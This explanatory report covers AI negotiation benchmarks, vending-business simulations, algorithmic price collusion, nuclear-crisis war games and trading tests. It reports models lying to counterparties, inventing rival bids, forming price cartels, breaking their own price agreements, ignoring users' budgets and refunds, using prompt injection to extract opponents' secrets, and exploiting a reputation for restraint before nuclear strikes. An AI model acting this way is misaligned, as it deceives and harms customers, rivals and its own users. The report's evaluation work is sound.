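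A chatbot can also spread persuasive messages from people other than its owner. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a fake video accused the Democratic Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated falsehoods from the video, which was linked to Russia, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. A voter who had scrolled past the video could then have seen the same claim in an AI tool's answer to their own question. Velez and colleagues did not test biased sources of this kind, but say they could have larger effects than the hidden instruction did.

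## How well do language models negotiate?

Negotiation gives testers a firmer result than persuasion does, because a company has to honour a contract it signs, while a voter persuaded by a chatbot may change her mind back within a month. The result is also usually a sum of money. These results matter in practice because Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI agents to negotiate with suppliers, according to MIT Sloan (2026).

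### What counts as a good deal?

Suppose a seller will take £60 or more for a desk and a buyer will pay up to £100. These limits are their reservation prices, which each of them keeps secret. The surplus is the total gain that a deal creates:

100 − 60 = £40.

The price decides who gets it. At £75, the seller gains £15 and the buyer gains £25. Researchers judge negotiators by five main measures:

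- The agreement rate is the percentage of negotiations that end in a deal.
- The share of surplus is one side's part of the gain. At £75, the seller's share is 15 ÷ 40 = 37.5%.
- Efficiency is the two sides' combined gain divided by the largest gain they could have made. If only the price is open, any deal between £60 and £100 is fully efficient. But if delivery would cost the seller £5 and save the buyer £20, the best possible deal is worth £55, and a deal without delivery has an efficiency of 40 ÷ 55 = 73%.
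- The cost of delay is the value lost while the two sides haggle. Researchers usually multiply the gains by a discount factor for every round after the first. With a factor of 0.9, a £40 gain agreed in the third round counts as 40 × 0.9² = £32.40.
- An irrational deal leaves one side worse off than walking away, as when the seller accepts £55.

The agreement rate is the easiest of these to measure, but also the easiest to misread. If an item costs the seller £60, a seller who accepts every offer of £60 or more will close many deals but may earn almost nothing. One who also accepts £55 will close even more deals but lose money on some of them. If the buyer can pay only £50, no price suits both sides, and a good negotiator should walk away every time.

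When a deal is possible, a negotiator's average share of the surplus is the agreement rate multiplied by the average share in completed deals. A seller who closes 95% of deals and keeps 40% of the surplus in each averages 38% overall, while one who closes 80% and keeps 60% averages 48%.

Even excellent negotiators will miss some good deals, because both sides have a reason to exaggerate when their limits are private. If the seller insists on £85 and the buyer swears she can't go above £80, they miss out on a £40 gain. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that, in general, no bargaining rules can secure every worthwhile trade when both limits are private, taking part is voluntary and no outsider subsidises the deal. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) cites this result as context for its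 finding that even the strongest models miss some of the possible gains.

### Choosing an opponent

Most tests set one model against another, which is cheap enough to repeat thousands of times, but a model can score well just because the others are weak. A scripted opponent, a program that follows fixed rules, gives every model the same challenge, but success against one script may not carry over to another. In simple games, researchers can calculate what perfectly rational players would achieve and measure how far a model falls short. Tests against people are the slowest and most expensive, but they are the closest to how a shop's sales agent would deal with customers.

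Early benchmarks mostly had models play each other. In the scoreable games published by Abdelnabi and colleagues in 2024, six parties negotiate over five aspects of a building project, such as the height of a tower. Each party has a secret score for every option and a minimum total it needs. A deal succeeds if at least five parties reach their minimum, including the two that hold a veto.

Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, reran this benchmark with more models. Performance was inconsistent from one game to the next, so they concluded that the benchmark doesn't support an objective comparison of models. They also found faults in the code. The benchmark penalised models for leaking their secret scores, but most leaks in the rerun happened because a model left out a formatting tag and the software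 then showed its private notes to the other parties. Models could therefore score worse at negotiation because of formatting errors.

Another early benchmark, NegotiationArena, has models haggle over a price, divide a sum of money and swap resources. Ríos, Manrique and colleagues repeated it with six newer models in *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025). In the haggling game, the seller's limit was 40 and the buyer's was 60, and every model played 120 games in each role. Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to do better than its opponents in both roles. Claude 4.5 Sonnet was the second-best seller but a poor buyer, a difference that a single ranking across both roles would have hidden.

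When Gemini and Claude each bargained with copies of themselves, the opening price strongly predicted the final one, with correlations of 0.91 for Gemini and 0.78 for Claude. Ríos and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, a bias in which the first number mentioned pulls later ones towards it. The opening price gave the buyer little information about the seller's costs, because the models often opened at 50 whatever their costs were. If higher opening prices had reflected higher costs, the buyer could have had a good reason to follow them.

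### Negotiating a supply contract

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) compared nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba with a theoretical optimum. In their test, a seller makes a product for 30 a unit, and a buyer resells it for 60. The buyer knows whether demand will be high (about 80 units) or low (about 40), while the seller knows only that both are equally likely. The buyer and seller have ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment.

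Rational players can reach a deal in an average of 1.25 rounds across the whole design. If the seller goes first, it makes an offer that only a high-demand buyer would accept. If the buyer refuses, the seller learns that demand is low and accepts the buyer's counteroffer in round two. If the buyer goes first, they agree in round one.

The table shows the main results from 2,160 negotiations in which each model played against a copy of itself. The last two columns give the value of the deals as a percentage of the maximum.

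| | Agreement rate | Rounds | Value before delay | Value after delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship models | 100.0% | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% |
| Mid-tier models | 99.9% | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% |
| Baseline models | 96.8% | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% |
| All models | 98.9% | 2.98 | 95.4% | 66.2% |
| Theoretical optimum | 100.0% | 1.25 | 100.0% | 96.4% |

The models almost always reached an agreement and found nearly all of the available value, but they took more than twice as many rounds as they needed. Liang and Xu varied how quickly each side's gains shrank with each extra round. The models kept 74.7% of the value when both sides' gains shrank by 10% a round (a discount factor of 0.9), and 61.2% when the buyer's gains shrank by 60% a round (a factor of 0.4).

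Liang and Xu call the discounted figure of 66.2% a stress test. Two AI agents can exchange offers in seconds, and few real contracts lose 10% of their value in that time, so a company using these models wouldn't necessarily lose a third of its money. The undiscounted 95.4% is a better guide to a routine order that closes within minutes, while the 66.2% is more relevant when a manager has to approve every offer and a supplier is waiting. The lower figure still counts against the models' strategic ability, because their instructions specified how much value they would lose by delaying. The flagship models took the longest, and their 8-point lead over the baseline models disappeared once delay was counted.

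Stronger models, however, were much less likely to accept contracts that lost them money, which their instructions told them to refuse. One side accepted such a contract in 19.2% of negotiations between baseline models, compared with 0.6% for mid-tier models and zero for flagships. A simple program that calculates the profit before signing could catch these mistakes. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, tested a related safeguard that checks each message against the negotiation's rules before the other side sees it. The safeguard made outcomes less variable for both models they tried, though with only 30 trials per condition.

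### An opponent that follows a script

When a model negotiates with a copy of itself, the results can't show whether it is a tougher bargainer than another model. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces TERMS-Bench, in which models haggle over a price with a program. The program has a secret reservation price, a level of urgency and a conciliatory, neutral or aggressive stance. GPT-5.2 puts the program's decisions into words but can't change them.

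Each of 13 models faced the same 1,800 negotiations, and in a third of them no deal was possible. Because the researchers knew the opposing program's rules, they could calculate the best strategy against it. The table shows selected results from the negotiations where a deal was possible, including those of a simple rule that moves 30% of the remaining distance to its limit with each offer.

| Negotiator | Agreement rate | Share of surplus per deal | Share of surplus overall | Percentage of optimum |
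|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 69.9% | 69.4% | 76.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 72.1% | 68.6% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 61.1% | 60.6% | 66.6% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 99.9% | 52.3% | 52.2% | 56.6% |
| 30% rule | 99.9% | 38.7% | 38.7% | 42.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 52.2% | 36.3% | 18.9% | 22.2% |

Doubao closed slightly more deals than Claude but on much worse terms. In the desk example, Doubao would gain about £21 on average and Claude about £28. Newer models weren't always better. Claude Opus 4.7 got 66.0% of the surplus, slightly less than its predecessor. When no deal could benefit both sides, the models almost never agreed to one.

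Comparing agreement rates across tests can be misleading. GPT-4o mini closed barely half of the possible deals here, but the baseline models in the supply-chain study, which included GPT-4o mini, together closed 96.8%. GPT-4o mini evidently reached deals much more easily with a copy of itself than with a program that holds out.

All 13 models did worse when the program's wording gave honest clues to its stance, losing between 0.9 and 6.3 percentage points of surplus. A skilled negotiator should have gained from these clues, but the models tended to concede too much to a friendly opponent and to react badly to pressure.

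Zhang and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 4.7 the correct odds on the opposing program's hidden traits, but this closed only 1% of Claude's gap to the optimum. Revealing the traits themselves closed the whole gap. Claude could evidently plan well against a known opponent, but not when it had to weigh several possibilities.

The optimum applies only to this program, and a person might respond quite differently to the same offers. The ranking does seem to hold for more realistic prices. When the researchers replaced their invented price ranges with data on 831 Amazon products, the 11 models they retested ranked in much the same order (a rank correlation of 0.90), though the program still behaved the same way.

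### Tough or friendly?

Bergemann and colleagues looked for the tactics that separate good bargainers from bad ones. They ran 15,000 negotiations among five leading models, in which each side had a private price limit. The most successful model opened far from its limit and then conceded gradually. It won the largest share of the surplus and closed the most deals. Moving in small steps lets a buyer stop at the first price the seller will take. As a buyer, the model that conceded most readily got the smallest share and closed the fewest deals.

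Bergemann and colleagues also tried to teach bargaining to two small open models, Qwen3 8B and 14B. Imitating example negotiations roughly doubled the models' share of the surplus but reduced the number of deals. They then used reinforcement learning, rewarding the models for good results as they practised against a fixed opponent. The number of deals recovered, but part of the gain in surplus disappeared. They attribute this to the reward, which was the same for sensibly walking away as for accepting a losing deal and so did little to teach the models to refuse bad offers.

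*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition run by researchers at MIT, in which 278 participants from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for AI negotiators. The agents then negotiated with each other 180,098 times, over matters including the price of a chair, a flat's rental contract and a job offer. GPT-4.5 rated each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (being friendly and understanding) and dominance (being firm and assertive).

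Walsh reports in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warm agents earned more than cold ones across all negotiations because they reached more deals. Many participants had expected ruthless agents to win. In completed deals about jobs and rentals, warm agents did earn less than cold ones. Dominant agents won better terms when they reached a deal but more often failed to reach one.

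Suppose a warm agent closes 95% of its deals at an average gain of £18, and a dominant one closes 75% at £22. The warm agent averages £17.10 per negotiation and the dominant one £16.50, although the dominant agent's completed deals look more impressive. (These figures are invented.)

The evidence on warmth is correlational, and people who thought of telling an agent to be friendly may also have written better instructions in other ways. It is compatible with the success of aggressive opening prices in Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, because a seller can ask for a high price, thank the buyer for her interest and come down slowly.

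Other successful methods depended less on manners. The overall winner of the competition told its agent to work through both sides' goals and possible concessions before making an offer. One of the agents that claimed the most value tried to get opponents to reveal private information through prompt injection, which means sending text designed to make another model follow the sender's instructions. A buyer who learns that the seller will take £60, for example, needs to offer only £61. A competition that allows prompt injection tests how secure the agents are as well as how well they bargain.

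### Against people

In text conversations about politics, AI was more persuasive than elite debaters and professional canvassers, but it has no comparable lead in bargaining so far. Writing quickly and at length seems to explain much of its success in politics, and that ability is less useful when a deal depends on a few numbers.

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed comparison, using exercises from MBA negotiation courses. In one exercise, 23 pairs of students negotiated a job offer with several terms and averaged 87.4% of the maximum total value. Two copies of GPT-5 achieved 96.0%, and two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 achieved 80.0%. Claude's result rose to 90.3% when the researchers added software that made the model track the other side's preferences and plan each round.

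Students also negotiated directly against GPT-5, because finding value together with a copy of oneself is a different task from winning it from a stranger. In 55 sessions, they bargained over a similar job offer just after a lesson on this type of negotiation, and GPT-5 had the same planning software. In another 89 sessions, they bargained over the price of a property. The students were always the sellers in these sessions and GPT-5 was always the buyer, so it is hard to separate skill from the advantages of each role.

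Zhu and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 matched or exceeded the MBA students overall. The students are a respectable standard, but they have far less experience than the fundraisers who lost to Claude. Some models may also have succeeded partly by lying. The estimated rate of lying was about 40% for Gemini 3 Pro and 34% for GPT-5.2, but much lower for xAI's models.

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) also found that people and language models gained similar amounts from bargaining. It compared 216 people with several models and with specialised programs that calculate probabilities, all in the same games. The specialised programs gained the most, through aggressive offers that others often rejected.

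*LLM Rationalis?* is more pessimistic. It found that people adjusted to how strong their position was, while four leading models pushed for an extreme price regardless. Such a model would hold out for nearly £100 for the desk even if the buyer could get another one next door. More capable models did no better, which conflicts with the wide gaps between strong and weak models in *PieArena* and TERMS-Bench. This may be partly because *LLM Rationalis?* tested changes in bargaining power, and a model that ignores them can still do well in a balanced negotiation.

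*Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (De Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra et al., 2026) compared nine language models with purpose-built negotiation programs in a simulated freight market. The language models did significantly worse than the two strongest programs in 32 of 36 comparisons and significantly better in none. But the language models were open ones small enough to run on one workstation, and one failed mainly because it kept missing the 90-second time limit. Leading commercial models might do much better.

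Carriers in the freight market also compete for customers. A customer who has agreed a price can still switch to a cheaper carrier, so an agent can negotiate a good price and end up with no business. One program that had trained only in isolated negotiations won a customer 62% of the time in a balanced market but 16% when customers were scarce. Most benchmarks for language models involve just two parties, so they would miss this kind of failure.

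### Does the better agent win?

If people send AI agents to bargain for them, those with better agents may profit at the expense of those with weaker ones. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) describes research in which agents buying and selling for consumers differed widely in skill. Ríos and colleagues, summarising the same research, add that some agents ignored the budgets their users had set.

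Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested how well models negotiate over real belongings. Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to sell and buy, and each employee received a budget of $100. Their agents then bargained without further human involvement. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in the one version of the market whose goods the employees actually exchanged.

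Anthropic ran three other versions for comparison. In two of the four versions, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, then its best model, or the smaller Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more on average than Haiku when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. The mean price was about $20, so each difference was about 12 or 13% of that. Opus users also completed about two more deals each than Haiku users.

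People represented by Haiku didn't seem to notice that they got worse deals. Someone who sells a lamp for $15 can't see that a better agent would have got $18. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated their deals 4.05 on average when Opus represented them and 4.06 when Haiku did. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a split that could easily be chance.

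The participants were volunteers from one company bargaining with colleagues, and both models came from the same developer. Liang and Xu's results suggest that a model's strength matters less when the agents come from different developers. Among OpenAI's models, replacing a GPT-5.2 buyer with the weaker GPT-5-mini lowered the buyer's share of the surplus from 37.9% to 35.2%. But Alibaba's flagship, Qwen3-Max, got only 27% of the surplus as a seller against other developers' flagships, even though it created nearly as much value as they did when bargaining with itself. Gemini 3 Pro got 48% as a seller and 67% as a buyer.

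These differences seem to reflect tendencies more than skill. When models bargained with copies of themselves, buyers got an average of 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. A company could therefore lose money by using a capable model in the wrong role, and a general ranking of AI models wouldn't show this risk.

The user's instructions may matter too, but the evidence conflicts. In *Project Deal*, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices those users had requested. In Liang and Xu's experiments, the discount factors in the instructions explained 90% of the variation in the split that their design produced. One likely reason is that Liang and Xu told both agents how patient each side was. A patient seller can hold out for more if the buyer knows that the seller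 loses little by waiting, but in a real market the buyer might think the seller was bluffing.

People may not want to hand over the whole negotiation to an AI. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) cites an experiment with more than 200 participants, who preferred an AI adviser that left them in control, although they got better results when an AI negotiated for them.

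Users also care about more than price. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026), 180 people chose the better of two negotiations. A score based on profit alone predicted their choices with an accuracy of 0.68, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Accuracy rose to 0.80 when the score also included how far the buyer had brought the price down and how closely the purchase matched what the buyer wanted. In *Project Deal*, one employee's agent negotiated successfully for a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

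## Can language models plan against rivals in business and politics?

Most negotiations end within a few rounds, but running a business or managing an international crisis takes hundreds of decisions, and early ones limit later ones. A shopkeeper who spends all her cash on stock in January may be unable to pay the rent in March, and a rival she tricks will be more careful next time.

Researchers test models' long-term strategy in board games and in simulated businesses, markets and wars. A model's final score depends on its skill, its willingness to lie or threaten, and its instructions, but rarely shows how much each contributed.

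### A year in the vending business

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated vending machine for a year. It starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee, and has to find suppliers, haggle over wholesale prices, order stock and set its own prices. Its score is the money it has at the end. According to Epoch AI's guide to the test, also titled *Vending-Bench 2*, this second version added failed deliveries, customers who demand refunds and suppliers who try to exploit the model.

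According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the software drops old material as the model's memory fills up. The model therefore has to keep notes on what it has ordered and whom it has paid.

The table shows the top of the leaderboard in September 2026. Each figure is an average of five runs.

| Model | Final balance |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 ± 1,074 |
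| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 ± 2,094 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 ± 1,181 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 ± 1,338 |
| Grok 4.6 | $9,047 ± 1,604 |

In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 beat its main competitors with just over $8,000, according to Futurism, and the best score nearly doubled over the next seven months or so. Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy would earn about $63,000, four times as much as GPT-6 Astra earned.

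This is mainly a test of planning and record-keeping, although haggling well also helps. It is a weaker test of strategy against rivals, because no other shop competes for the model's customers. Some early failures had little to do with business. For example, one model tried to contact the FBI about the $2 daily fee. Latent Space's *Reality*, a podcast with Andon Labs' founders, covers the incident.

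### When the other shops are models too

In Vending-Bench Arena, several models compete by running vending machines in the same place, and they can email each other, trade goods and send money. They know that the others are AIs, but they go by human names that hide which model is which. The Japanese site TechFeed describes a round held on 24 July 2026, in which GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400, Claude Opus 5 with $7,000 and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with $3,200. Opus 5 had earned more than Sol when each ran a machine alone, so solo results don't always predict who will win against rivals. But one round with a $400 gap doesn't establish that Sol is the better competitor.

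Sol got some of its advantage by undercutting a minimum price it had proposed itself. According to TechCrunch, quoted in Reece (2026), all three models were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that none of them sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14.

An invented example shows why a single cent could be enough. Suppose 90 customers a day divide evenly among the three machines when prices are equal, and all go to the cheapest one when they aren't. Keeping the agreement earns each model 30 × $0.65 = $19.50 a day. Charging $2.14 earns Sol 90 × $0.64 = $57.60 a day until the others respond. The trick required both talking and planning, since the promise kept the other prices up while Sol undercut them.

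It also required a willingness to break a promise, and models differ in this. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors but performed worse. The model joined price cartels less often, and Andon Labs found none of the deception it had seen in Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Opus 4.8 may have made less money because it was less capable in some respects, rather than because it was more honest. It also did worse on Blueprint-Bench 2, one of the company's robotics tests, where lying to suppliers gives no advantage.

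Claude Fable 5, which Andon Labs tested soon afterwards, went back to the old tactics. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that the model told a supplier about a cheaper offer that didn't exist, and planned to make a rival dependent on it for stock so that it could dictate the rival's prices. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 also invented rival bids, broke truces and ignored refunds. The article cautions that a simulation doesn't prove a model would act this way in a live business.

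The instructions partly explain this behaviour. They tell the model to do whatever it takes to maximise its bank balance, and the score doesn't depend on how it made the money. The test therefore measures what a model will do when its owner seems to care only about profit. A model told to deal honestly might behave quite differently, although Sol's rivals had the same instructions and did not set that trap.

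### Shops with real customers

Trials in real shops test models with people who don't follow a simulator's rules. In an early trial at a newspaper's offices, one AI agent ran a large kiosk with $1,000 and another acted as its chief executive. Futurism reports that they bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ruined the business. Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* had manipulated the kiosk's agent into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

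Later shops have had mixed results. Andon Labs signed a lease on a café in Stockholm and gave an agent called Mona a budget and full authority over it. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reported strong early trade. According to Slashdot, however, a visitor to an AI-run shop in San Francisco in September 2026 found no customers and nothing useful for sale, and the shop was losing money fast.

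Curiosity about an AI manager may have brought people to the café, and a human manager might have failed in San Francisco too. Such trials are useful for finding failures that a simulation leaves out, but they can't show how a model compares with an ordinary shopkeeper.

### High prices without an agreement

The cartels in the Arena relied on messages. Software can also keep prices high without exchanging a word, which economists call tacit collusion. They often measure it with a profit index:

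index = (observed profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The competitive profit is what a firm earns when no firm can gain by changing only its own price. The monopoly profit is what it would earn if a single owner set every firm's price. If the competitive profit is 10, the monopoly profit is 16 and the observed profit is 14, the index is (14 − 10) / (16 − 10) = 0.67. The firms have captured two-thirds of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring.

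In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing products over 300 rounds. After each round, each agent saw both prices and its own sales and profit, and could write plans for the next round. The researchers instructed each agent to maximise long-run profit, but did not suggest cooperating or reveal that the competitor was also a machine.

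Prices settled above the competitive level under both prompts Fish and colleagues tried, and wording that most shop owners would consider harmless had a large effect on what customers paid. One prompt included a repeated instruction not to undermine profits, and led to profits close to those of a monopoly. The other included a reminder that charging less than a competitor usually sells more. It led to an average profit of 28.6, or 0.55 on an index that runs from 0 at the competitive profit (22.29) to 1 at the monopoly profit (33.75).

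In February 2026, the researchers repeated the test with GPT-5.2 and the first prompt. The average profit was 27.19, so the index was

(27.19 − 22.29) / (33.75 − 22.29) = 0.43.

This is well below GPT-4's result with the same prompt, but still far from competitive.

A failure to notice that a lower price would be more profitable seems unlikely to fully explain the agents' high prices, because GPT-4 reliably found the most profitable price when it had no competitor. To test the agents' reasons directly, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulation to an earlier round, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let the simulation continue. The agent then set substantially higher prices than it had the first time, so worry about price wars can cause high prices. It is less clear how much this worry contributed to the original result, since only 239 of the 88,419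 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned a price war.

The agents had some reason to worry about price wars, because when one cut its price, the other tended to cut its own for several rounds. They also tended to match price rises. When the researchers told the agents to prefer earlier profits to later ones, prices barely changed and the agents wrote about price wars more often, even though a firm that cares little about the future should be less afraid of retaliation.

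When an agent with the first prompt faced one with the second, the second agent exploited these high prices by charging less and earned more, much as Sol did with its one-cent cut. A high profit index is therefore a poor measure of strategic skill. It reflects how two agents tend to behave together, and the prompt can change it without making either agent more skilled.

Similar behaviour appears in other markets. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents that chose how much of several products to sell ended up dividing the market between them. Fish and colleagues also had two agents bid repeatedly for an item worth the same to both. When the prompt stressed the benefit of low bids, each agent kept an average of 11.5% of the item's value as profit, compared with 0.6% when it stressed winning.

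The simulated markets are much simpler than real ones, where costs change and new competitors can enter. But the question already matters in practice, because airlines including Delta and Virgin Atlantic have adopted pricing tools that use generative AI. Asking a model whether it will collude is not a reliable check. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether using it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it answered no, even though an agent built on the same family of models had done something very similar.

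### Diplomacy, poker and hidden roles

Board games have clearer winners than business or politics. In Diplomacy, seven players compete to control Europe. They negotiate in private and then reveal their moves simultaneously, and the rules don't require them to keep their promises. In 2022, Meta presented Cicero, an AI system that played 40 anonymous online games against people. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of players who played more than one game.

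Cicero, which played the game Diplomacy, combined a language model with a separate planning program. The planner chose the moves, and the language model discussed them with the other players. Winning required both talking and planning, but the result doesn't show that a language model can plan by itself. Payne (2026) notes in *AI Arms and Influence* that earlier programs had already become superhuman at versions of the game without communication, and that later studies of Diplomacy found impressive negotiation but also a troubling tendency to deceive.

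Poker requires planning with hidden information, and a player can win without saying anything. Social deduction games, by contrast, are played mostly by talking. Some players have a secret role, such as traitor, and the others try to identify them. A traitor has to lie to win, so a model may lose because it is unwilling to lie, even though the rules allow lying.

Albayaydh and Zhao summarise two collections of such games from 2024, GTBench and GameBench. Language models were competitive in games with chance or hidden information, but struggled in games with neither. Luck may explain part of the difference, because a weaker player wins more often when cards or dice affect the result. The models tested are now more than two years old. A newer test, Cattle Trade, combines auctions, bargaining and bluffing in a single game of 50 to 60 turns, which is closer to the mix of skills that business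 requires.

Tournaments often rank players with Elo ratings, a system from chess. A rating rises when a player does better than expected and falls when it does worse. If one player's rating is d points higher than another's, its expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5. Equal ratings give an expected score of 0.5. A 200-point lead gives 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.5)) ≈ 0.76, or about three wins in every four games.

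The rating depends on who else is in the tournament, so 1,500 points among language models and 1,500 among human grandmasters mean different things. It is also only valid if one number can describe a player's strength in every match, an assumption that failed badly in Payne's simulated nuclear crises.

### Leaders with nuclear weapons

Payne, a researcher at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers, loosely based on the early Cold War. He ran 21 games. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played once against itself. In every turn, a model went through three steps:

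1. It assessed the situation and how far it could trust its opponent.
2. It predicted the opponent's next action.
3. It announced what it intended to do and privately chose what it would actually do.

Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to how much further it had gone. The side with more territory won, and a large enough lead ended the game at once. Nuclear actions had a 5–15% chance of an accident that made them more extreme than the model had chosen.

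The table shows wins and losses, leaving out the games that models played against themselves.

| Model | No deadline | Deadline | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 8–4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 6–6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 4–8 |

Claude's overall record corresponds to a lead of about 120 Elo points over its opponents, but its record in games with a deadline corresponds to a deficit of about 120 points. A single overall rating would have hidden this difference. The figures are rough because each model played only 12 games with a deadline. Those games also used different scenarios from the rest, so time pressure may not be the only cause.

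The models' actions matched their announcements about 70% of the time. Claude's milder actions matched 84% of the time, but when the stakes were higher, it usually went further than it had announced. The record of earlier turns showed this pattern, but its opponents failed to adapt. Gemini's actions matched its announcements only half of the time, which made it hard to predict but also hard to trust.

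In its most dramatic game, GPT-5.2 acted with restraint for 18 turns, sometimes after threatening stronger action. On the final turn, it ordered nuclear strikes on military targets, and an accident turned them into all-out war. Gemini had predicted a conventional attack. Payne suggests that GPT-5.2 exploited its reputation for restraint, but leaves open whether it did so deliberately. A player with no such plan might make the same moves if it became desperate as time ran out.

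GPT-5.2 lost every game without a deadline because it rarely escalated when its opponents did. This seems to reflect reluctance more than poor forecasting. On a scale that ran up to 1,000, its forecasts of the opponent's action in these games were off by an average of 97 points, compared with 85 for Claude and 149 for Gemini. It tended to expect milder actions than its opponents took.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice through accidents. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Nuclear threats and strikes seldom deterred opponents, who de-escalated after only 25% of them.

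The scoring rules rewarded escalation, so these alarming figures partly reflect models playing well. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that in an earlier simulation by Rivera and colleagues, peaceful actions were more common than escalation and nuclear strikes were rare. Even there, every model escalated at first. That simulation used different models as well as different rules, so the comparison is loose. Payne also cites a 2024 study in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a US–China crisis. This is better evidence of a general tendency because the models and experts played the same scenario.

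A model's willingness to answer also depends on how the task is presented. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested nine models in a game where only one country has nuclear weapons. Several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a strike, but all nine took part when the decision was described as a move in an academic game. A model that refuses an official's direct request for advice might therefore recommend a launch in a planning exercise about the same crisis.

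## Can language models make money by trading?

Trading seems to avoid several problems of the tests described so far. The score is a sum of money, and the opponents are real people and firms with money at stake. A model that trades live also can't have memorised the answers, because nobody knows tomorrow's prices. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, a post by an AI research company that runs trading contests, contrasts live trading with exam-style tests, whose questions soon end up in the text that models learn from.

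Trading tests don't separate skill from luck well. Prices move so much for reasons nobody could have foreseen that a bad trader can easily do well for a few months, and most published tests last less than a year.

### How long does it take to tell skill from luck?

The usual measure of trading performance is the Sharpe ratio, which divides the average return above a risk-free rate by the variability of returns. If a model earns 10 percentage points a year more than a savings account, and its yearly returns have a standard deviation of 10 points, its Sharpe ratio is 1, which many fund managers would be happy with.

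Over T years, the uncertainty in that average is about 10 / √T points. Dividing the average by its uncertainty gives the t-value:

t ≈ Sharpe ratio × √T

Researchers usually look for a t-value of at least 2, because luck alone produces a result that far from zero only about 5% of the time. A strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1 takes four years to reach a t-value of 2 (1 × √4 = 2). After four months its t-value is 1 × √(1/3) ≈ 0.58, and a trader with no skill would do at least that well in more than a quarter of four-month periods.

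Contests make the problem worse because attention goes to the winner. If ten traders have no skill and their results are independent, the best of them will have a t-value of about 1.5 on average. Over four months, that is a Sharpe ratio of about 2.7, and an investor who saw only that figure would think the trader was exceptional.

To allow for a rising market, researchers compare a model's return with that of a market index, or estimate how much of the model's return came from holding the market and particular types of share, such as those in fast-growing companies. The rest, called alpha, is the part that could reflect skill at picking shares.

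### Tests the model has already seen

A backtest tries out a trading method on past market data, so it can cover years of trading in an afternoon. But it is vulnerable to leakage, where the model's training data already contains the outcomes being tested. The training data of a model trained in 2025 includes reports that Nvidia's shares soared in 2023, so the model needs no skill to buy them in a backtest of that year.

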